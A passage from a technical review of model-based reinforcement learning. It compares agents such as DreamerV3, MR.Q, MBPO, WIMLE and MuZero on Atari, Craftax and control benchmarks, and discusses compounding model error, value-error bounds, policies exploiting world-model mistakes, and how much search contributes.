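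DreamerV3 is well ahead on Atari, but on continuous control only PPO does worse overall. DreamerV3 failed almost completely on the robots that were hardest to control. With body-sensor input, it scored 22 out of 1,000 at making a dog stand, while MR.Q scored 967. On the humanoid version of the same task, the scores were 5 and 868. With image input, none of the agents learned anything useful on the humanoid tasks.

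TD-MPC2's planning did help on some individual tasks. TD-MPC2 beat MR.Q at making a one-legged robot hop (425 to 251) and a humanoid walk (754 to 662). MR.Q's higher average with body sensors comes mostly from the four dog tasks, where it scored between 569 and 967 and TD-MPC2 scored between 265 and 506.

Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2, a search-based agent, outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. The tasks included Atari 100k and control from both sensor readings and images.

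The Gym results are less reliable than the others because they cover only five tasks and vary between research groups. Liu and colleagues used newer versions of the same tasks and a different reference agent. Their mean for MR.Q, 1.50, was almost the same as Fujimoto and colleagues' mean, but TD7 fell from 1.57 to 1.16 and TD-MPC2 from 1.04 to 0.36. Changing the reference agent alone would probably move all the scores in the same direction. In the same experiments, NASDAQ scored 1.79 on Gym, 805 on control from body sensors and 606 on control from images, slightly ahead of MR.Q on the last two.

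DreamerV3's lead over MR.Q on Atari is larger with more data. On Atari 100k, its mean score is about 37% higher and its interquartile mean about 32% higher. After 10 million frames, the leads are 47% and about 62%. More than a quarter of this later gap in means comes from one game, Up'n Down, but the interquartile mean gives less weight to such outliers. DreamerV3 apparently makes better use of additional Atari data, though its network has about 40 times as many parameters. MR.Q still does better in some games after 10 million frames, such as the racing game Enduro, where it scored 1,845 points to DreamerV3's 476.

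### Craftax after a million steps

In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave each agent one million steps in Craftax-classic, a fast near-copy of Crafter. They chose it because it generates a new map for every episode, which makes it harder for agents to succeed by memorising moves.

They report two measures. The *reward* is roughly the average success rate over the game's 22 achievements. The *score* is closer to a geometric mean:

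score = exp(average of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Suppose one agent always unlocks 11 achievements and never unlocks the other 11, while a second agent unlocks each of the 22 half the time. Both have a reward of 50%. The second agent's score is also 50%, but the first one's is only about 9%.

Dedieu and colleagues first improved a model-free PPO agent. Adding a larger network and a small recurrent memory raised its reward from 47.4% to 55.5%, slightly above DreamerV3's published 53.2%. Adding the larger network without the memory hurt performance. The improved agent trained in 15 minutes on one GPU.

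They then built a transformer world model like IRIS's and made three changes.

The first change was to train the policy on both real and imagined experience, as Dyna does, instead of on imagined experience alone. Training on imagined experience starts only after 200,000 real steps, when the model is reasonably accurate. Starting it immediately cut the final agent's reward from 67.4% to 33.5%.

The second change simplified how the model represents images. A Craftax-classic image is a grid of 9 by 9 tiles, each 7 pixels wide. The agent stores a list of the tiles it has seen and replaces each tile in a new image with the number of its closest match. If no stored tile is similar enough, it adds the new one to the list. Existing entries never change, so the same number always means the same tile. In IRIS, what each number represents keeps changing while the transformer learns to predict the numbers.

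The third change is that the transformer predicts all 81 tiles of the next image at once, from the previous images and actions. IRIS predicts an image's tokens one at a time, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it. The change almost halved the training time and made rollouts more accurate.

| Agent | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| DreamerV3, published result | 53.2% | 14.5% |
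| Improved model-free agent | 55.5% | 16.8% |
| Basic transformer world model | 31.9% | 5.0% |
| + real experience | 43.4% | 8.9% |
| + separate codes for tiles | 58.9% | 19.4% |
| + fixed list of tiles | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| + parallel prediction | 67.4% | 27.9% |

The final agent was the first to exceed the expert humans' average reward at this budget, but only narrowly. The human average comes from 100 episodes by five players and has an uncertainty of 10.5 percentage points. The agent's score is still far below the human score, so it has mastered the common achievements but not many of the rare ones.

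Part of this success depends on knowing the size of the game's tiles. When Dedieu and colleagues cut the image into patches 5 pixels wide, the reward fell to 57.3%, about two points above the model-free agent's. With patches 9 pixels wide, it fell to 45.6%, ten points below the model-free agent's. An agent would not have this advantage in a game without a regular grid.

On the harder, full version of Craftax, the model-based agent earned only 5.4% of the maximum reward and the model-free agent 4.6%. The best earlier agent had earned 2.3%, even though it received the map as symbols rather than images. Most of the gain over that agent therefore came from the model-free improvements.

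Burchi and Timofte (2025) introduced EMERALD in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*. With more data, this agent also beat the expert humans' score, reaching 58.1% on Crafter within 10 million steps and unlocking every achievement at least once. They found that DreamerV3's compressed code often lost small but important details, such as diamonds and arrows. EMERALD keeps a separate code for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over the image. It predicts these codes in a few parallel passes, keeping the most probable ones each time and predicting the rest again. Because EMERALD had ten times as many steps, its score doesn't show whether it learns faster than Dedieu and colleagues' agent.

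### Gains from predicting events

In *From Observations to Events* (January 2026), Peng, Li and colleagues improved two existing kinds of world model by making them predict *events* as well as observations, without changing how their policies learn. In an image, an event is a significant change at a pixel, such as when a ball moves across it. A statistical model of each pixel's usual brightness labels these events, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

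The agent gives extra weight to the parts of the image where something happens, which ordinary reconstruction doesn't do. The exception is when a large part of the image changes at once, such as when the player enters a new room. In that case, the agent doesn't use the event loss and focuses on the observation.

Peng and colleagues report gains of 10% to 45% over the original world models on Atari 100k, Craftax and continuous control. The gain was 55% in Breakout, where the agent has to follow a small ball. The agents can learn their policies in imagination without the event predictor, so its benefit must come from better latent states and dynamics.

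### What share of the gain comes from imagination or search?

Dedieu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that imagined data helps. Their policy has its own image network and doesn't use the world model's features, so better features from the model can't explain its improvement. Reward rose by 20 points from the earlier model-free agent to the final agent. The larger network and memory account for 8 of those points, and adding imagined experience accounts for the other 12.

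Even this 60% is probably an upper limit on the value of the imagined data itself. After warm-up, each training cycle collects 4,608 real steps and generates 144,000 imagined ones, about 31 per real step. The policy therefore receives many more updates than the model-free agent's, and the experiments include no model-free agent that makes a similar number of updates on replayed data. Training also took about 50 times as long, 759 minutes instead of 15. Imagined data also could not replace real data, because an otherwise identical agent that trained its policy only in imagination earned 55.0%, about the same as the model-free agent.

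On Atari 100k, a larger share of the gain seems to come from learning to predict. NASDAQ had a mean score of 0.38 without its prediction tasks and 0.93 with them, while DreamerV3 reached 1.25. If we treat the rise from 0.38 to 1.25 as a single gain, prediction accounts for 63% of it. The share is 61% using the interquartile mean and 55% using the median. The remaining 37% to 45% would include the effects of imagination, a network about 40 times larger and every other difference between the two agents. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has turned NASDAQ into DreamerV3 one change at a time.

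BBF is another reason not to credit the rest of DreamerV3's gain to imagination. It achieves nearly twice DreamerV3's mean score without using imagined data, thanks to a large network, frequent updates and self-prediction. Chen and colleagues' agent does about as well as BBF on the interquartile mean, and none of its main components is a predictive model. An agent can therefore learn quickly on Atari without learning to predict what happens next, if its value updates are stable enough.

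The evidence that search helps on this benchmark is stronger than the evidence for imagination, since EfficientZero V2's mean score is 8% higher than BBF's and its median is 40% higher. But search can't account for the whole score, because the first EfficientZero lost more than half of its mean score when Ye and colleagues removed its consistency loss and kept its search. The early resets and the differences between the networks also make it impossible to tell from these comparisons what percentage of the score is due to search.

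On continuous control, MR.Q beats both DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on average without using imagination or planning, so the average results show no clear benefit from either. TD-MPC2 still wins at hopping and humanoid walking, which suggests that planning helps with particular movements. Fujimoto and colleagues note that MR.Q is not equipped for hard exploration or for tasks that require memory, so their results don't rule out a larger benefit from models there.

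## How do model errors limit learning in imagination?

DreamerV3's model predicts each imagined step from its own previous prediction, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of a rollout. Researchers call this *compounding error*. If a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, a 15-step rollout is correct throughout with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. For 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.37.

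*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a lemma that bounds how error grows in models with random outcomes. If the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most ε, its probability for any event after H steps is off by at most Hε. With ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.15 after 15 steps. After 100 steps the bound reaches 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

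### From prediction errors to value errors

A wrong prediction only harms learning if it changes the estimated value of a policy. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result, limits how large that change can be. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, give a version for policies trained in a model. If the policy is the same one that collected the data, their bound is

real return ≥ return in the model − 2γ r_max ε / (1 − γ)²

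where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the model's one-step error. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, it is 333 steps, and its square is about 111,000.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted return above 333. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the bound allows an error of about 2,216, which is too loose to be useful. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the maximum return, the model could make only about one mistake in 6,600 steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in predicted reward matter much less. An error of 0.01 in the predicted reward at every step changes the return by at most 3.3.

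The 99% example also gives a tighter limit. After t steps, the imagined and real trajectories still agree with probability 0.99ᵗ, and once they differ, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the expected differences with the discount gives a limit of 256 instead of 2,216. Doubling the model's error rate to 2% raises the limit only to 290. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), by Lobel and Parr, proves a bound that also grows more slowly than the model's error and cannot be improved, even in its constants.

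A limit of 256 out of 333 is still discouraging, but it describes the worst case. It assumes that every mistake does as much harm as possible and that the model never recovers. Many mistakes do no harm, such as the one involving the steady lamp in the charging-dock example. The calculation also assumes that the agent runs its model indefinitely, which neither MBPO (Janner and colleagues' method) nor DreamerV3 does.

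### Short rollouts from real states

Earlier model-based agents often began their rollouts at the start of the task, so a long task needed a long rollout. According to Janner and colleagues, compounding error forced researchers to test these agents on shortened versions of the benchmarks. MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) instead picks random states from the replay buffer and runs the model for a few steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions. Many short rollouts can cover the whole task because the real states come from every part of it.

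A world model is more likely to be accurate on states in the replay buffer, because it trained on them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the longer a rollout runs, the more its states may differ from those in the buffer.

Janner and colleagues tried to calculate the best rollout length, k. A longer rollout depends more on the current policy and less on old ones, but it also contains more model error. Let ε be the model error and ε_π the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. In their first bound, apart from a common factor, an extra step reduces the error term by γᵏε_π and increases it by ε + 2ε_π. The increase is always larger, so the best k under this bound is 0, which means not using the model at all.

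The 2ε_π in the cost comes from an assumption that the model gets much worse whenever the policy changes. Janner and colleagues checked this by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. Its error did grow as the policies changed, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data. With the measured error ε′ in place of ε + 2ε_π, another step is worthwhile as long as

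γᵏ ε_π > ε′

If γ = 0.997, ε_π = 0.10 and ε′ = 0.09, the best rollout length k is about 35 steps. If ε′ rises to 0.10, the best length is zero. The formula is too sensitive to use for choosing k in practice, but it shows why a model can help and why it has to be accurate first.

A short rollout leaves out most future rewards, so DreamerV3 adds its critic's estimate of them at the end. In the 99% example, an exact critic would cut the worst-case error from 256 to about 46. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 14% chance that the rollout ends in the wrong state.

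The critic isn't exact, however, and it learns mostly from imagined returns. If the model stopped changing, repeated updates would move the critic towards the policy's value in the model, including the errors of a full-length rollout. Short rollouts therefore limit the error in each update but not the error that builds up over many updates. Limiting this accumulated error requires new real experience, which corrects the model and provides new starting states.

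### How a policy exploits a model's mistakes

Model errors do more harm than they would if they affected every policy alike, because training favours the policy with the highest predicted return, and that return can be high because of an error.

A policy trained in a learned model can learn to rely on the model's errors, a problem called *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which the real route takes seven steps, but the model also allows a three-step route through a wall. With a discount of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the real route is worth 0.74 and the impossible one 0.90. A policy trained in the model will therefore walk into the wall in the real maze, stay there and earn nothing. If the model instead had a wall where the maze has a gap, the agent would only take a detour.

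An agent can exploit a model's errors even when the model is accurate on average. The model in the maze, for example, could be wrong about only one cell. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* includes a guarantee that choosing the option with the highest predicted value loses at most 2ε. This holds only if every option's prediction is within ε of the truth, so a single badly overrated option is enough to break the guarantee.

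*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better in reality and the other is better in the model. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Roughly, a model is exploitable if even one small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality.

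The result proves only that such a pair exists. Training may never find it, and the difference in value may be tiny. The paper also considers a relaxed definition that ignores small differences, and derives a safe horizon within which an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation.

As with MuZero, acting in the real environment gives some protection against model errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall, the agent tries it and the model trains on the result. An agent with a fixed dataset can't test predictions this way, so the usual substitute is pessimism, which penalises the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. This also discourages good behaviour that the dataset doesn't cover.

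Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead repair the model by asking which of two imagined sequences looks more realistic. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% when the comparisons focused on uncertain states, and to 93.2% when they used states chosen at random. A program with access to the true rules made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. A model trained only on comparisons needed about a million of them to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

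### Five strong agents with weak models

An agent's score doesn't measure how good its world model is, because the agent keeps collecting real data throughout training. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) evaluated the models separately. They trained five agents on Atari 100k, froze each agent's final world model, and used the agent's own method to train a new policy from scratch inside it. They then tested the new policy in the real game, which it had never learned from.

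Pong returns range from −21, when the player loses every point, to 21.

| Agent | Pong return after normal training | Pong return of new policy from frozen model | Atari games in which the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

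Four of the agents had almost mastered Pong, but the policies trained in their frozen models all lost badly. DreamerV3 was already losing before the test, so its score could not drop as far. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of the full Atari comparison because each game would have taken more than two weeks on one graphics card.

Each agent and each new policy was trained only once, and results were averaged over 20 episodes. The reported spread therefore reflects variation between episodes, not between training runs, and another run could change the result for any one game. But the new policy did worse in 93 of the 104 comparisons and better in only seven, which is hard to attribute to chance.

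The size of the loss varied widely. In Road Runner, Simulus's new policy kept 27,545 of 33,255 points, while TWISTER's kept only 2,490 of 19,940. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, including Krull, where random play earns about 1,600 points. A policy that does so much worse than random play has probably settled on a useless action.

Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generated when run for up to 512 steps with a separate policy that had learned in the real game. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. The ball interacted wrongly with the paddle in TWISTER's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. STORM's model failed to respond properly to the player's actions, which may explain its zeros, since a policy can't learn which action is best if the model's predictions hardly depend on actions.

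These rollouts are a harsh test because they are far longer than DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps and use a policy the model never trained with. The images looked consistent under the agents' own policies, which is a reason not to judge a model by watching its own agent play in it.

### Giving the ball more weight

The Pong ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can reconstruct almost the whole image correctly but omit the ball, which is essential to the game. Lu and colleagues added a loss that averages the squared error over the ball's pixels alone, so the ball's small size no longer reduces its influence. An image-segmentation model located the ball in the recorded frames.

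To test this loss, they trained all five kinds of world model on the same 100,000 recorded steps, with three runs for each setting. They then trained the same kind of policy on the images from each frozen model:

| World model | Pong return with the ordinary loss | Pong return with extra weight on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
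| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The extra loss helped four of the five, though none of the resulting policies won on average. STORM's model still responded poorly to actions, a problem that showing the ball more clearly doesn't fix.

The gains are probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues tried three strengths for each model and kept the one with the best Pong return, which is also the result they report. The choice of strength matters a lot, since DreamerV3's model scored −13.4 at a strength of 0.1 but −21.0 at both 0.01 and 1.

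Changing the recorded data helped Simulus's model more than giving the ball extra weight in the loss. When the model trained on steps collected by STORM instead of DIAMOND, its policy scored 1.0 without any extra loss. The weighting method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters, and Lu and colleagues tested it only in Pong.

### Does new experience keep the model right?

Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model can help an agent without simulating the whole game well. It may only need to generate useful data close to the current policy's behavior, while new real experience corrects the model as the policy changes.

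This was tested by freezing the model partway through training. The agent kept playing the real game, and its policy kept learning in the frozen model. Every run lasted 1.5T, where T is the normal length of training, so even a model frozen at T was used for another 0.5T.

| Model frozen at | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
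| 0.5T | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| 0.75T | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| T | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3 fits the explanation best. After its model stopped changing, its policy lost nearly every point, even though the agent was still collecting real starting states. Model exploitation would produce this result, because the policy can drift towards behaviour that works only in the model, and nothing corrects the model.

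The other agents' results fit less well with the idea that new experience keeps the model accurate. If it does, freezing the model earlier should do more harm. But freezing DIAMOND's model earlier did less harm, and Simulus did better with a frozen model than with one that kept training. Lu and colleagues describe STORM's behaviour as non-monotonic, but its final scores follow the expected order. They report one score per setting with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise.

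Simulus supports part of the explanation. A new policy trained in its final model scored −11.6, but its existing policy scored 18.9 after continuing to train in a model frozen at T. The existing policy was already skilled and kept receiving starting states from its own games. The model was apparently good enough to maintain a strong policy but not to train one from scratch. A model can therefore be useful only near the current policy's behaviour and still not need constant correction. For DreamerV3, and to a lesser degree DIAMOND and TWISTER, constant correction seems to matter as well.

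### When one imagined step is already too many

Model-based agents can fail even with one-step rollouts, where model errors can't compound. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found such failures when they compared MBPO with SAC, the model-free agent it builds on. MBPO beat SAC on six robot tasks from OpenAI Gym. With the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it usually did worse than SAC, and on six it never improved on its random initial policy. Both suites use the same physics engine. ALM, which imagines in a latent space and builds on a different model-free method, also failed on those six tasks.

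In Gym, the model's one-step error settled well below 25% of the size of the correct answer. On the failing tasks, it stayed above 25%, and for a one-legged hopping robot it exceeded 100%. On a humanoid standing task, even a small share of imagined data severely reduced the return.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so the predictions were perfect. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but it still didn't consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks in this test. Model error therefore can't be the only cause. MBPO also makes 20 updates per real step, while SAC makes one, and that many updates can make networks less able to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks let MBPO learn to control a four-legged robot, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks.

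Barkley and Fridovich-Keil initially concluded that the gap was fundamental. Less than a year later, their paper *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced most of the complete failures to two fairly ordinary faults in the model.

One fault comes from the difference in scale between states and rewards. MBPO trains a single network to predict both the robot's next state and the reward. For the humanoid, the state has dozens of numbers, while the reward is one number between 0 and 1, so errors in predicting the state dominate training. The model learned to predict rewards near zero even where the real rewards were much higher. Since 95% of the training data came from the model, the critic learned to assign low values to all actions.

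MBPO's other fault is that it predicts the change in the state instead of the next state. This often works well when the state changes slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the model's predictions much more uncertain.

The fix scales the state and reward targets separately and has the model predict the next state directly. Both changes were necessary. With them, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed, and it still performed well in Gym. So the 2024 failures are evidence against one widely copied model design, not against imagined data in general.

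The repaired agent still fails both tasks with the hopping robot. The robot has a contact sensor whose reading changes abruptly when its foot touches the ground, and MBPO predicts each value with a single Gaussian, which can't represent such a change. With the sensor removed, the repaired agent matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two variants of MBPO that reject or penalise uncertain imagined data, including MACURA from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. Neither learned to make the humanoid stand until it received the same repair. Filtering can't help much if the model has learned the wrong rewards and few of its predictions are worth keeping.

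### Weighting imagined data by uncertainty

One way to reduce these problems is to build a more accurate model, as Dreamer 4 does for Minecraft. Three methods from 2026 instead change how much the agent relies on its model.

Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, keep MBPO's short rollouts from real states but give uncertain predictions less weight. Their agent, WIMLE, has seven world models. Each receives a state, an action and some random noise, so it can produce several outcomes for the same situation. WIMLE measures the standard deviation σ across all these predictions and gives the imagined step a weight of

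w = 1 / (σ + 1)

A step on which all predictions agree has a weight of 1, the same as real data. The weight falls to 0.5 at σ = 1 and to 0.2 at σ = 4. Later steps of a rollout usually have larger σ, so they count for less without a fixed cutoff.

WIMLE also avoids modelling the possible outcomes as a single bell curve. For each real transition, a model makes several predictions, each from different random noise, and training moves only the closest one toward the real outcome. Different noise values therefore come to produce different outcomes, whereas an ordinary model trained on squared error would predict their average.

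Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 control tasks, with a million steps and ten runs each. On HumanoidBench, a set of difficult humanoid tasks, WIMLE solved 8 of 14, while the strong model-free agents SimbaV2 and BRO solved 5 and 4. On the humanoid running task, it needed far less experience than the best competitor.

In ablations on the running task, setting every weight to 1 made the agent learn more slowly and at times do worse than a version with no model. With the weights, performance improved as rollouts grew from one step to four and then six, and stayed about the same at eight. Replacing the model with an ordinary Gaussian model also hurt performance considerably, even with the weights in place.

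WIMLE changes the model as well as the weights, and it predicts the next state directly, as the repaired MBPO does. This fits the finding that filtering alone didn't fix MBPO.

The weights don't reduce the effect of a mistake that all the models share. If all seven predicted the same route through a wall, that step would count as much as a real one. Someone must also choose the rollout length for each task. Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested the method only with body-sensor input.

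### Learning only from real transitions

In Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, the model never produces training data. The agent, QWM, trains its policy and value function only on real transitions and uses the model to choose actions. The policy proposes several actions, the model predicts where each leads, and a small tree search compares them. For each action, the search calculates

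score = ½ [ Q(s, a) + r + λV(s′) ]

Here Q is the critic's direct estimate, r is the predicted reward, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the predicted next state. Suppose Q is 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B, r is 0 for both, and V(s′) is 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B. With λ = 0.2, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.35, so the search chooses B. The predicted state's value has only a fifth of the weight of the critic's estimate, so the model's predictions can change the choice when the critic's estimates for two actions are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

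If the model is wrong, the agent takes a worse action. This can affect which data it collects, but the transitions it records still show what really happened. MuZero also searches with its model, but it trains its policy on the search results, so model errors can affect learning more directly.

Dong and colleagues tested QWM on simulated robot-arm tasks in which the agent receives a reward only for completing the task. They added the search to two existing model-free agents, EXPO and RLPD, and both learned faster. The gains over EXPO were largest on the harder tasks, such as assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. They also tested five tasks with image input, using a video generator with five billion parameters as the model. Search improved results overall on these tasks, even though the agent used it only while collecting data.

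They also report that TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 succeeded only at lifting an object, the easiest of four tasks, even with more frequent rewards. These results are weaker evidence about the value of real training data than the comparison with EXPO. QWM is EXPO with search added, but it differs from TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 in many ways, including that its model learned from demonstrations beforehand.

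Model errors still limit how far ahead the search can look. A depth of two generally worked best, and deeper searches risk relying on worse predictions. Considering too many actions could also hurt, probably because a larger set is more likely to include one whose value the model greatly overestimates. Searching also adds computation to every decision, which could be a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

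### Penalising uncertain plans

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) also uses the model to choose actions, but it penalizes plans whose value is uncertain. It replaces the planner in an agent such as TD-MPC2 or BMPC, a successor to TD-MPC2 whose policy learns to imitate the planner. It takes five short plans from the policy and improves each by gradient ascent, which calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted return. This requires 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 in TD-MPC2. As in TD-MPC2, a value estimate covers everything after the last planned step.

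The agent has several value functions, and the penalty at each step of a plan is 0.01 times the mean of their estimates times the standard deviation between them. For the same relative disagreement, the penalty is therefore a larger fraction of the value when values are large. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the penalty is 10, or a tenth of the value, but with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.1, or a hundredth.

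On 24 control tasks, using Dream-MPC as the planner for trained BMPC agents raised the interquartile score by 26.7%. The penalty contributed little of this. Spieler and Behnke removed one component at a time on four tasks:

| Version | Acrobot swing-up | Humanoid run | Button press | Humanoid reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dream-MPC | 596 | 531 | 0.67 | 4,348 |
| No uncertainty penalty | 583 | 524 | 1.00 | 4,239 |
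| No gradient ascent | 579 | 496 | 0.97 | 2,362 |
| Policy alone | 564 | 458 | 1.00 | 2,117 |

Removing the penalty lowered three scores by less than the variation between runs and raised the fourth. Gradient ascent made a much larger difference on the reaching task. The penalty mattered more when Spieler and Behnke used their planner throughout training. But adding the penalty to TD-MPC2's original planner lowered performance on all three groups of tasks.

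Dream-MPC also needed a good policy. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it averaged 433 points on the DeepMind Control tasks, compared with 657 for the original planner. Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's small effect with BMPC to that agent's more accurate value estimates.

The evidence for limiting the model's influence is therefore stronger for WIMLE's weights and QWM's use of real training data than for Dream-MPC's penalty. But WIMLE tested its weights on only one task, and QWM's robot-arm tasks don't overlap with the other two methods' benchmarks, so these results can't show which approach is better.

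## How accurate is MuZero's model, and how much does search add?

In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues checked MuZero's model for errors by varying how long trained agents searched. In Go, they compared MuZero with AlphaZero, which has a perfect model. Both agents had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, so its model still worked in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. The agents' networks also differed, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the model, but a seriously flawed model would probably have made MuZero fall behind.

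Search added much less in Atari than in Go. The mean score over all 57 games rose until about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and declined slightly. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which means acting from the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari and that the policy network has absorbed most of the benefits of search by the end of training. Giving the agent a perfect model could separate these explanations, because longer searches should then help if the learned model was the problem, but not if the policy network had little left to gain.

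Two further tests used only Ms. Pac-Man. In one, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network's size and the amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's loss with a model-free Q-learning loss and removed the search. This version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score, about the same as R2D2's. In the other, they trained agents with different numbers of simulations per move and evaluated them all with 50. Agents that searched more in training improved faster, but even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, produced an effective policy.

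### Search helps mostly during training

MuZero uses search to produce policy targets and to choose moves, both when generating training data and after training. In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off separately. They tested eight tasks, which were the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three control tasks with a two-link pendulum that must be swung up (Acrobot), a running cheetah and a standing humanoid. They trained ten agents per task for each variant. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

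| Search for policy targets | Search to collect training data | Search in the final evaluation | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The first variant still looks one step ahead in the model, so it isn't purely model-free. Better targets add about 22 points to its score, better data adds 20, and the two together add 44, so the benefits seem largely separate. Search during the final evaluation adds only the last 10 points. This search was crucial in Acrobot and Go but made little difference elsewhere.

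Deep searches were rarely necessary. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, and deeper trees made Minipacman agents worse. The number of simulations mattered more than depth, but too many simulations also hurt performance in many of the tasks.

With the learned model, raising the number of simulations to 625 after training lowered the score by a median of 4.7 points. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, searches of 25 to 625 simulations raised the original score by a median of only about 2 points. In most of these tasks, the trained policy therefore had little to gain from search even without model errors. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the simulator. But the simulator contains information that the player can't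 see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Breadth-first search tries every action in turn, whatever the policy network recommends. Sokoban has five actions, so after five simulations this search has tried each one once and picks the one with the highest value. Even with the simulator, the resulting agent played much worse than the policy network alone. The simulator makes no errors, so the problem must be the value network, which is apparently unreliable in positions that the policy rarely reaches.

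Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator helped more, but these agents still scored far below what they would have if trained directly on the new mazes.

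### Measuring the model's errors

He and colleagues measured how well MuZero's model predicts returns. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies throughout training. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the value error as

error = | Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |

where the sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, r is the real reward and r̂ is the model's prediction. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up. If the pole stays up for ten steps but the model predicts no reward after the sixth, the error is about 4. The value network plays no part in this measure.

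The first test evaluated each model on the policy that had collected its training data. The errors were close to zero for very short rollouts but grew with every added step, up to the rollout length used in training. MuZero's models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy they had the most data about.

Next, He and colleagues took every possible action sequence from a state, eight steps long in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training. This pattern became clearer later in training, possibly because the agent's choices had become more predictable, which would leave the model with less data about the alternatives.

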